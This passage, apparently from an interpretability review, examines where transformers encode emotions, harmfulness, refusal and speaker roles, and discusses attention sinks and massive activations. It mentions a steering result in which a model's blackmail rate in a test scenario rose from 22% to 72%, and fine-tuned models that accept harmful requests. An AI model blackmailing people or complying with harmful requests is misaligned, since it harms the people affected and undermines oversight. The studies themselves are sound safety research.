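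To separate the user's emotion from the reply's, they wrote eight prompts in which the two should differ. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are harmless. The reply began "I appreciate you sharing this, but I need to be direct". Probe values at the user's final punctuation and at the colon correlated at only $r = 0.11$. The "loving" vector rose at the colon for all eight prompts, whatever the user's mood.

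Next they generated the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the probe values over them to measure the reply's emotional tone. The values at the colon predicted these averages much better (correlation $r = 0.87$) than the values at the punctuation ending the user's message did ($r = 0.59$).

These figures come from only eight prompts. Measuring many emotions on each prompt gives more data points, but they aren't independent. The choice of user token may also widen the gap. All eight prompts end with "What do you think?", and the measured token appears to be the full stop before that question, so only the colon comes after the direct request for the model's opinion. Probing the question mark instead would have given a closer comparison.

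The 0.11 correlation probably comes from a different set of emotions than the other two. If all three came from the same values, the full stop and the colon together would predict the reply's emotions almost perfectly, which is implausible.

Another test changed only one digit. A user says they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. The higher dose is life-threatening. Early layers showed no systematic difference at the digit. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, although the user is cheerful in both versions. This difference peaked sharply at the colon. Because the rest of the text is identical, the difference must reflect what the dose means in context.

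A similar pair of prompts described a marriage as going through a "good" or a "hard" time, then continued with identical sentences about an anniversary party. In late layers, the "happy" vector still differed slightly between the two prompts throughout the shared sentences, and the difference was large again at the colon.

These results show that the reply's emotional tone can be decoded at the colon. It is less clear whether later tokens depend on the colon for that tone, because the steering experiments didn't isolate that position. In a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail, steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, but Sofroniew and colleagues applied the vector throughout the scenario. In a test of preferences, they steered only at the tokens that named an activity. Adding the "blissful" vector there made the model choose the activity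 more often, and adding the "hostile" vector made it choose the activity less often. The answer came several tokens later, so later positions must have read the altered vectors. Emotional information can therefore affect the output from earlier words in the prompt, not only from its last token.

Two replications found the same broad arrangement of the emotion vectors in open models, with pleasant and unpleasant emotions at opposite ends of the main axis, but neither tested the colon. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used a Gemma 2 model with no chat training. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found that the best layer differs between models. The match with human ratings of pleasantness peaked at layer 16 of 42 in a small Gemma 4 model and then faded, while in Apertus-8B it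 appeared only in the second half of the network. Anyone repeating the colon experiment would therefore have to choose the layer separately for each model.

### Emotions that return when needed

Sofroniew and colleagues call the emotion vectors "local" because they mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase, not a character's lasting state. For example, the "happy" vector can be strongly active during an enthusiastic user's message while the "calm" vector is not, and "calm" can then rise at the colon before a measured reply.

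One experiment on how a person's emotion persists used 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions and a later sentence mentions both again. When a word such as "her" referred to a calm friend, the "calm" vector was weak at that word in the early layers and rose in the later ones. The vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. Attention heads could produce this pattern by finding the earlier description of the right person and copying the emotion to the new mention. If so, the emotion need not be present at every token between mentions.

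An emotion vector can be local without being most active on the emotion's name. In the Gemma replication, Hollowell found that when a document contained the name, the vector peaked on it only 6.1% of the time. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content of their own.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a more permanent signal that would let a probe detect a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the emotion has no bearing on what the speaker is saying. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed their emotion, hid it, or talked or wrote about something else. On held-out dialogues, it identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for random guessing.

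The classifier barely responded to most text in ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that it may have learned quirks of the training dialogues. They suggest that if the model does keep a lasting emotional state for each character, that state may be encoded nonlinearly or be implicit in the keys and values stored at earlier tokens.

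The second possibility fits the way attention works. If a user mentions early in a conversation that her dog has died, a head can retrieve "sad" from that sentence when a reply calls for it, perhaps at the colon. A probe on the tokens in between would find nothing. (The failed search is also what one would see if no such state existed, so it doesn't establish this account.)

### Harmfulness at the request, refusal at the template

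Refusal shows a similar split between the end of the user's message and the end of the template. Earlier researchers found a "refusal direction" in the residual stream and often treated it as a measure of how harmful a request is. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's vectors encode harmfulness separately from refusal. They compared the vectors at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template.

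The model usually refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so most requests can't show whether a vector reflects harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the model's mistakes, which were harmful instructions it accepted and harmless ones it refused. At each position, they located one cluster of vectors for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the vectors for the mistakes.

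| Instruction | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful, refused | Harmless, accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, accepted | Harmful, refused |

The vectors at the instruction's last token grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the template's last token grouped by what the model was about to do. *HARC* (2026) reports the same structure in five model families.

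The difference between the two cluster centres at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the end of the template gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2 these directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so this kind of steering can't show that the two directions have different roles.

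Zhao and colleagues designed a "reply inversion" task to tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart. The prompt states what a user wants, such as to make a cake, and asks whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so a harmful request should get the positive word. When the request was harmless, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They concluded that the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mainly makes it use refusal language.

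Readers of the study questioned what "refusal" means here. The refusal rate in the first steering test counts replies with stock phrases such as "Sorry", while in the inversion task it counts the answer "No". But "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it, so perhaps a direction that produces "No" doesn't control refusal at all. The researchers replied that they named the direction for its effect, which is to make the model produce words that express refusal in the context. This may be shallower than a decision to decline. They expected a mixture of the two behaviours if the model weren't instructed to choose between "Certainly" and "No".

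The objection mainly weakens the result for the refusal direction. For a harmless request, "No" is the correct answer, but a push towards negative words would also produce it. An unchanged "No" therefore can't show that the refusal direction doesn't affect the assessment of harm. When the request was harmful and the correct answer was "Certainly", adding the refusal direction produced "No", which suggests that it promotes negative words regardless of the question. The result for the harmfulness direction is stronger because changing "No" to "Certainly" goes against the usual language of refusal.

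The steering tests use directions that Zhao and colleagues computed at two positions. The tests don't show that later tokens depend on what those positions normally contain, so none of this shows that the model reads harmfulness at the instruction's last token.

### The two positions after further training

Further training a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. The model might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might distinguish them as well as before but refuse less. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations with 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models.

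They trained linear probes on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, at the request's last token and the template's last token. Then they applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. A newly trained probe could succeed by finding the information in a different form, while an unchanged probe tests whether the original form survives. They measured the distance between the two groups of probe scores as

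$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is a group's mean score and $\sigma$ the pooled standard deviation. Dividing the fine-tuned model's $d'$ by the original model's gives the share of the separation that remains.

At the request's last token, this share stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including some that complied with most harmful requests. At the template's last token, the median was 0.87 in models whose refusals had held up and 0.38 in those whose refusals had weakened. Less separation remained at the template's last token in models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more (a rank correlation of −0.87).

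The same pattern appeared among requests within a single model. Scores were scaled so that harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones averaged 1 before fine-tuning. At the template's last token, the harmful requests that a model accepted after fine-tuning had a median score of 0.39, while those it still refused scored 0.62. At the request's last token, the accepted ones still scored 0.95.

Training on new answers also changes the template's last token in general, since that position produces the first word of every answer. To gauge this general change, Cao and colleagues used a probe for whether a request was long or short. Its separation at that token fell to 0.72 in models that kept refusing and 0.58 in models whose refusals weakened. The harmfulness probe's separation held up better than that in the first group and much worse in the second, so general disruption can't explain the whole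 effect. A newly trained probe recovered some of the loss, with a median of 0.67 instead of 0.38, so part of the information was still there in a different form.

The difference between the positions is clearest on harmless requests that only sound harmful, which chat models often refuse by mistake. In the original models, the probe at the template's last token flagged 47–83% of these requests as harmful, while the probe at the request's last token flagged only 1–6%. But on harmful requests from new sources, the request probe flagged only 27–51%, compared with 97–99% for the template probe. The request probe's near-perfect accuracy on the main test set depended partly on the harmful and harmless requests coming from different collections. It tracks the content of a request more closely than the template probe does, but it doesn't reliably detect harm.

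Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position and didn't examine the other template tokens. It remains unknown how information about harm at the end of the request turns into the first word of a refusal.

### The marker or the role?

The word "Assistant" may matter because training attached special behaviour to that particular token, or because it is one of several cues that produce a more general representation of who is speaking.

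In the emotion study, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant had separately assigned emotions, and computed vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether that speaker was the human or the assistant. The vectors for the other speaker's emotion were nearly perpendicular to these. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names hardly changed the vectors. The model seems to represent emotions as belonging to the current speaker or the other speaker, without a special set for the assistant, although the study may have missed one.

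Part of the emotional pattern at the colon also exists before chat training. Probe values at the colon in the pretrained model correlated with those in the final Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $r = 0.83$ on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Training raised the probe values for emotions such as "brooding" and "reflective" and lowered them for emotions such as "playful" and "exuberant". These changes were larger in later layers.

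Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested the role label directly. They put the same text in an Assistant, User or System message and compared the resulting vectors in 25 open models. Only the template tokens differed. In 13 models, the Assistant version stood apart from the other two. Seven of these could also identify the Assistant messages as their own when asked who wrote them, and no model could do so without this difference in its vectors. (The text didn't have to be something the model had generated, so "own" refers to the label.)

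To test whether the models used this difference, Li and colleagues identified the eight directions in each layer along which the Assistant and User versions differed most. They then replaced the Assistant version's values along those directions with the User version's, leaving the template unchanged. Before this edit, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when asked who had written an Assistant message. Afterwards, the probability was at most 0.07 in that model and in the five others they edited. The reverse edit made models say they had written User messages, but the size of its effect ranged from 9% to 126% of the normal difference between the two roles.

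The edits also affected the model's behavior in a game with no explicit question about authorship. In the game, a message says that its writer has chosen a secret number. The model should reply "Go ahead" if the message is its own and start guessing if the user wrote it. Five of the tested set-ups could play the game reliably, and in each, at least one of the two edits shifted the model's role in the predicted direction.

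The role marker creates the difference between roles, but the model then relies on a learned representation that researchers can change without touching the marker. That representation spreads through the message. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between an Assistant and a User message was as large in the last third of the text as in the first, while the difference between a User and a System message halved. When researchers restricted their edits to particular positions in the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, they found that the model reads the role mainly at the tokens that close the message. In these models, the closing tokens hold information about the whole message that later positions use, much as a comma can for a clause.

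Twelve of the 25 models didn't set the Assistant's messages apart, so the same kind of label can have different effects in different models. A label can still have a large effect on behaviour. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models an incorrect claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, within their own reasoning and asked them to check their work. In other runs, they repeated the claim under an outside label, such as a user message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the most effective outside label raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. On maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. The rate was 60% when the claim was repeated in a user message and 87% when it was repeated in a memory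 block.

Repeating the claim also puts a second copy closer to the request to check it, so the label isn't the only change. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested Qwen2.5 72B with brackets and other wrappers that assign no role. The wrapper accounted for part of the improvement and the role label for more. The effect didn't require a distinctive tool token.

Models can also infer a role from how a passage is written. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used probes trained on identical text under different labels and found that a passage's style can outweigh its label.

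The final template tokens also don't always determine whether the model answers as the assistant or as a character. Danilov and colleagues found four early-layer features in Gemma 3 that, when used for steering, made the model respond as the default assistant and comment on how it would play a character instead of playing it. Three of these worked even after the character had spoken, but only when the steering covered at least part of the user's next message. Steering from the reply onwards was not enough, which suggests that the model begins to determine who will answer while it is still processing the request.

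## Positions with large activations and little content

In most transformers, the first token receives more attention than any other, even when it is only a start-of-sequence marker. The heads that attend to it copy almost nothing from it. Its activation vector is usually also the longest in the sequence, sometimes by a factor of several hundred. Heavy attention and a large activation at this position are therefore misleading signs of where a model stores a concept.

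### A place for unused attention

A head's attention weights must sum to 1. If a head's job is to find the landmark that a pronoun refers to, it still has to distribute all its weight when the text mentions no landmark. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, give this constraint as a widely discussed explanation for attention sinks. High attention alone doesn't make a token a sink in their definition. The token must also have too little content to account for the attention. (In image models, patches of plain background can be sinks too.)

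Suppose a head gives the sink a score of 5 and ten other tokens a score of 0. The sink's weight is

$$a_{\text{sink}} = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + 10e^0} = \frac{148.4}{158.4} \approx 0.94$$

When a head gives the sink 94% of its attention, each of the ten other tokens gets 0.6%. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head adds only about 6% of the average of the other ten value vectors to the residual stream. Without the sink, each of the ten tokens would get 10% of the attention, and the head would add the full average of ten irrelevant vectors.

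The head can still copy information when a relevant token appears. If that token scores 8, it gets 95% of the weight and the sink's share drops to 5%. The sink's score therefore works as a soft threshold that a token has to exceed before the head copies much from it.

A sink doesn't need any content to be useful. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) added a sink token to diffusion language models and fixed its value vector at zero in every layer, and the models still improved. In ordinary models the sink's value is small but not zero, and both *Contribution Weights* (2026) and *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that it tends to point away from the values of content tokens. In the example, the ten other tokens contribute 0.06 times their average value. If the sink's value were −0.05 times that average, its 94% weight would cancel about three-quarters of their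 contribution.

In real models, attention sinks can take a large share of the attention. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 15-billion-parameter model trained as a baseline, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer. Models also come to depend on these sinks. A program can save memory on long texts by discarding the keys and values of the oldest tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) recounts earlier findings that predictions collapse once the first few tokens are discarded, and that keeping just four of them prevents this.

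The first token cannot hold a summary of the text, because the causal mask lets it read only itself. When every prompt opens with the same marker, its vector at any given layer is the same in every prompt. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, tested more generally whether heavily attended positions contain information about the text. They trained probes to identify which of four topics a Wikipedia passage was about. As the mask would lead us to expect, the probes did poorly at the most attended positions, which received up to 99% of a head's attention. Accuracy there was 22%, slightly below chance. The highest accuracy was 41.5%, at a position that received under 0.4% of the attention, but some of that is probably luck, because it was the best result from thousands of combinations of position and layer, tested on only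 64 passages.

### Where massive activations come from

Massive activations usually appear at the same positions as sinks. A few of the residual stream's several thousand channels reach values hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in Llama and Qwen models.

In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the feed-forward network in layer 7 writes the extreme values. They persist because the middle layers typically add values to those channels that are 100 to 1,000 times too small to cancel them. The feed-forward networks in layers 35 and 36 then remove them by writing similar values with the opposite sign.

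The feed-forward networks in these models multiply two linear readings of the same input vector. In the layer that creates the massive activations, the two readings for the affected channels are almost the same, so the output is close to a square:

$$\text{FFN}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

Here $h$ is the input after normalisation, $s$ is a direction that all the affected channels share, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number for each channel $k$. A vector that extends ten times further along $s$ gets 100 times the output. Most tokens' vectors barely extend along $s$, so their outputs are not unusually large. The shared direction also explains why the same channels always spike together, in nearly fixed proportions.

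The first token reaches this direction because it attends only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a fixed linear function of its own vector, and training can shape that function to push the vector towards $s$. Sun and colleagues tested every vocabulary token in first position in seven models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so at other positions.

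A full stop or newline can also end up with large activations and little content, for a similar reason. In early layers, many heads at these tokens put most of their attention weight on the token itself, which isolates it almost as much as the causal mask isolates the first token. A comma comes to summarise a clause in nearly the opposite way, by taking in information from the words before it.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found that massive activations begin abruptly at one layer, and they identified that layer in models of several sizes and families. In Qwen3 4B, the model they studied most closely, it is layer 7. This model adds no special opening token, so the first token is an ordinary part of the input, but after layer 7 the first token's vector pointed in almost the same direction for prompts from different tasks. The learned weights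 of the normalisation step just before the feed-forward network also contributed by boosting the channels in which the first token was already strong.

It isn't settled how much this depends on the first position rather than on a particular token. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the opening marker to a later position in Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, a sink appeared at its new position. In the Llama model, replacing the marker with an uncommon word cut attention to the first position to under 5%. This is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' finding that nearly any token in the first position produces large activations, unless it matters that the studies used different models and that Ruscio and colleagues measured attention, not activations.

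### What normalisation does to them

Before each attention step and each feed-forward step, these models rescale the vector at every position to a standard length. (This is one of the rescaling steps left out of the update equations near the start.) With $d$ channels, and ignoring some learned weights, the operation is

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Take three invented vectors with four channels. Tokens A and B have massive activations in the first two channels, while token C is ordinary.

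| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | (800, 600, 3, 1) | (1.6, 1.2, 0.006, 0.002) |
| B | (800, 600, −2, 4) | (1.6, 1.2, −0.004, 0.008) |
| C | (2, 1, 3, 1) | (1.03, 0.52, 1.55, 0.52) |

A and B differ clearly in the last two channels before normalisation, but afterwards they are nearly the same vector. A and C both have a 3 in the third channel before normalisation, but the next layer receives 1.55 in that channel from C and 0.006 from A.

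Each head computes almost the same key and value for any token with massive activations, whatever the prompt. Sun and colleagues say these vectors act like extra parameters of the model. An attention sink forms in heads where ordinary tokens' queries are closer to this nearly constant key than to other tokens' keys.

The small numbers in A's last two channels are still in the residual stream. A probe that standardises each channel separately could easily tell A from B, although heads in the middle layers hardly receive the difference. Information at such a position can be decodable and yet have almost no way to affect the output, at least until the last layers cancel the massive values.

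### Can a model have one without the other?

In ordinary models, sinks and massive activations appear together. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B, the length of the first token's vector and the attention to that token jump at the same layer. Shi and colleagues saw sinks in the layers after massive activations began, and concluded that the massive activations cause the sinks.

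Sun and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave, on average, more than 30% of its attention to some position in the first half of the text. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
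|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalise each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Also normalise each block's output, but normalise inputs only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace normalisation with a bounded function of each channel | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Train only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Three of the changes removed most of the massive activations and left the sinks in place. The model with the bounded function had more sinks than the original, still mostly at the first token. So massive activations are one way to form a sink, and a model that can't use them forms sinks another way. The two findings are compatible if Shi and colleagues' conclusion is limited to models with the usual design.

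The last row seems to show the opposite, with enormous activations and few sinks. Sun and colleagues take it as evidence that sinks help heads ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. But they measured sinks on texts of 64 tokens, and this model had never been trained to predict anything so early in a text. Its behaviour on these short texts may not represent how it handles long ones.

Shi and colleagues also argue that sinks contain useful information, because removing them hurts performance. They zeroed a share of the channels in the first token's input to attention, in every layer from the one where the massive activations begin. Zeroing a tenth of the channels slightly raised a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B's average score on five benchmarks, from 64.4 to 64.9, while zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.9. However, the score would also drop if the model had merely learned to put its unused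 attention on the first token. When they fine-tuned the model with every channel zeroed, it averaged 62.2, so it could learn to do almost as well without whatever the first token had provided.

### How a large vector distorts a reading

If a feature's direction has length 1, the feature's score at a position is usually the length of the activation vector there times the cosine of the angle between that vector and the direction.

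| Position | Length of vector | Cosine with feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Relevant word | 50 | 0.3 | 15 |

The feature scores highest at the opening marker, but its cosine there is only 0.02. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so this is no evidence of a connection. The cosine at the word is 0.3, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The next layer also normalises its input, after which the feature is 15 times stronger at the word than at the marker.

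Comparing cosines corrects the ranking in this case. It also helps to measure the same position on unrelated prompts, because a score of 20 that appears on every prompt doesn't distinguish between them. A probe trained at that one position can correct for this constant, but in an average over positions its effect depends on prompt length. A score of 20 at the marker adds about 0.95 to the mean of a 21-token prompt and about 0.1 to that of a 210-token prompt, so longer prompts would appear to contain less of the feature.

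The same imbalance affects the training of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which usually minimises the squared error of the reconstruction. If an SAE misses 10% of each vector, the squared error is 10,000 for a vector of length 1,000 and 25 for a vector of length 50. One opening marker would count as much as 400 ordinary tokens, and the SAE would use features to reproduce a vector that never changes.

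People who train SAEs therefore commonly leave out the first position, often along with other special tokens. Some instead rescale every vector to the same length before training. Dividing the whole dataset by a single constant, which is also common, doesn't solve the problem because it leaves the ratios between the vectors' lengths unchanged. If an SAE was trained without the first position, any features that activate there are extrapolations and should be ignored.

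Excluding only the first position may not be enough. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in Mistral 7B, the vectors at the first token and the first newline are hundreds of times the median length by layer 2, while the vectors at later newlines have ordinary lengths.

### Is this full stop a sink or a summary?

The Mistral result means that two newlines in the same text can need opposite interpretations. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from a newer kind of model. In the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the massive activations were concentrated at "Summer" and the first full stop.

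Punctuation can draw heavy attention without being the usual kind of attention sink. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (September 2026), Adler, Byers and Crovella examined boundary tokens, such as newlines and punctuation, in Llama 3.2 3B. Each occurrence drew 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as a content token but lacked the massive activations expected of a sink. In the channels where the opening token has its extreme values, the median activation size was 0.71 for boundary tokens and 0.73 for content tokens. The extra attention also came from different queries than those that attend to the opening token.

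So most boundary tokens in this model don't substitute for the opening sink, though a median over all occurrences could miss a few exceptions, such as the first newline in each text. Boundary tokens could still hold summaries, as the evidence on commas suggests some do, but Adler and colleagues didn't test what heads copy from them. They were trying to explain why a method for predicting average vectors failed on this one model.

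A better way to distinguish a sink from a summary is to change the earlier text and compare the vectors. A sink's vector should barely change once the massive activations have formed, while a summary's should change with the content. A stronger test is an interchange intervention, which replaces the vector at the punctuation mark with the one from the other text. If the mark is a sink, the two vectors are nearly identical, so the output should stay the same instead of changing to match the other text.

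Replacing the vector with zeros can't distinguish a summary from a sink, because it removes either one. When it removes a sink, every head that used the sink spreads its attention over other tokens instead. This is another reason for caution about Chauhan and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 depended on its full stops in early layers. Their swaps between texts don't have this problem.

### Sinks that label other tokens

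Some sinks may carry information without summarising anything. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose a "catch, tag, release" mechanism for sinks that appear after the first token. Later tokens attend to the sink (catch), which adds the same vector to each of them (tag). The tokens carry this tag in their residual streams (release), and heads in later layers use it to find them as a group.

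They illustrate it with a task in which a model must average the numbers that follow a separator. Given 9, 2, separator, 4, 8, the answer is 6. In the first layer, 4 and 8 attend to the separator and receive the tag. The numbers 9 and 2 can't, because the separator comes after them. In the second layer, the last position attends equally to the tagged numbers and averages them. The separator provides the same tag to everything after it, whatever the numbers are, and never contains the 4, the 8 or their average.

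Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with suitable weights solves the task this way. The theorem does not show that every solution needs this mechanism, although they describe it as a proof that such tasks require it.

In Phi-3 Medium, one head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs fell into two clusters according to which sink each token had attended to. Similar clusters appeared in layer 17, so the grouping lasts, but this does not show that later heads use it. Zhang and colleagues also removed half the model's weights using three methods. The model learned better from examples in the prompt after the method that preserved the sinks than after the two that lost some of them. The methods differ in other ways too, so the loss of the sinks may not explain the result.

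If normalisation made every sink identical, two sinks would attach the same tag and later heads couldn't tell their groups of tokens apart. Either the sinks in Phi-3 keep some differences, or tokens receive different amounts of the same tag. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier explanations hold for the first token and theirs for later sinks, which depend on the prompt. In a revised version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, they report decoding meaningful properties from the tags, such as whether a statement is true.

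Even the first token can provide a little information when it varies. Qwen2.5 3B adds no opening marker, so its first token varies with the text. Ruscio and colleagues found two heads in layer 5 of this model where the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variance in the head's main output. They excluded deeper heads because the probes there were unreliable, so it isn't clear whether later layers retain this information. In chat prompts, the first token usually comes from the template and doesn't vary.

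*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* trained a classifier to detect false statements from patterns of attention to sinks. The classifier relied most on sinks with large value vectors, from which heads can copy substantial content. Some of these may not be sinks by Su and colleagues' definition. An attention plot can't distinguish them from sinks with little content, but the length of the value vector gives a first indication.

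### Models with gated attention

If sinks exist because a head can't output nothing, giving heads a way to do so should remove them. Qiu and colleagues tried this by adding a gate after the weighted sum of values:

$$o_i' = \sigma(W_g x_i) \odot o_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalised vector at the current position, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, whichever positions it attends to.

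In their 15-billion-parameter model, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average of each layer's largest activation fell from 1,053 to 94. Predictions improved slightly. The variants that worked less well are informative about the cause:

| Gate | First token's share of attention | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate for each head, set by the current token | 4.8% | 94 |
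| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| Applied to the values instead | 29.7% | 125 |
| Unable to close below one half | 45.1% | 892 |

A gate that can't close leaves the sink almost unchanged, as the explanation predicts. A gate that ignores the input has a similar result, at least in Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, where 41% of heads still had a sink. Only 6% had one when each head's gate depended on the current vector. Gating the values removed most of the large activations but reduced attention to the first token by only about a third, which is further evidence that sinks don't need them.

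Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in models of about one million parameters. Their models may have been too small, since the effect appeared in models with 7 and 15 billion parameters. They also note that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers, but that its developers have published no measurements of sinks in it.

The other 69 layers of Kimi K3 use linear attention, which merges earlier tokens into a running state of fixed size instead of keeping a key and value for each. A later token can't read "Needle" separately in those layers, but it still can in the 24 gated layers, so an experiment on where such a model stores something has to take the type of layer into account. Massive activations can also depend on the type of layer. In the study of hybrid models, they appeared in isolated bursts just before each full attention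 layer when such layers were rare, so a position could look normal in one layer and extreme a few layers later.

Gating makes attention weights harder to interpret. In an ordinary model, a head that puts 80% of its attention on "Needle" copies 80% of the value there. The same head in a gated model may copy almost nothing because its gate is shut. Removing the sink makes attention plots look cleaner, but readers also need the gate values to tell how much a head copies.

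## Images and game boards: where information about an object is stored

Transformers can also process pictures and game boards. Each position corresponds to a piece of the image or a square of the board, so it's easy to see what the position covers. The vectors at a dog's location often describe the dog, and the vectors for the grass behind it often describe grass. But a transformer can move information between positions in an image, as it can in a sentence, so the vectors at a location don't always describe what is there.

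### From an image to a sequence

A *vision transformer* cuts an image into equal squares, called patches, and converts the pixels of each into a starting vector. LLaVA 1.5, a widely studied model that answers questions about images, divides a picture into 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in all. The patches enter the network row by row. As Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, write it, the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ of a grid $W$ patches wide gets the index

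$$i = rW + c$$

with rows and columns counted from zero. In LLaVA, the patch in row 10, column 5 is number 245, and the one directly below it is number 269. Because neighbours in the picture can be far apart in the sequence, the model also needs information about each patch's place. LLaVA's image encoder adds a learned vector for each position, while Qwen2.5-VL makes attention depend on the horizontal and vertical distance between patches.

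These image encoders have no causal mask. In LLaVA's encoder, every patch can attend to every other, so after one layer the vector at a patch of sky can contain information about a dog in the opposite corner. Many encoders also have a class token, an extra position with no pixels, whose final vector represents the whole image.

### Background patches with very large vectors

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that a few image patches end up with unusually long vectors. In the largest version of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, most patch vectors had a length below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These long vectors usually belonged to patches of plain background that looked much like their neighbours. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

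Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single patch vectors to find out what the high-norm ones contained. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's place in the image | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Model of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Object category (ImageNet) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

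Probes were also worse at reconstructing a patch's own pixels from high-norm vectors than from other vectors. The vector for a patch of empty runway can therefore contain information about the type of aircraft on the runway but have lost much of the information about the patch itself. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the model detects patches with redundant content and reuses them to store and process information about the whole image.

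Su and colleagues count such background patches as attention sinks because their pixels carry little information. But the patches' vectors hold a lot of information, because a background patch can attend to the rest of the input, unlike a language model's opening marker.

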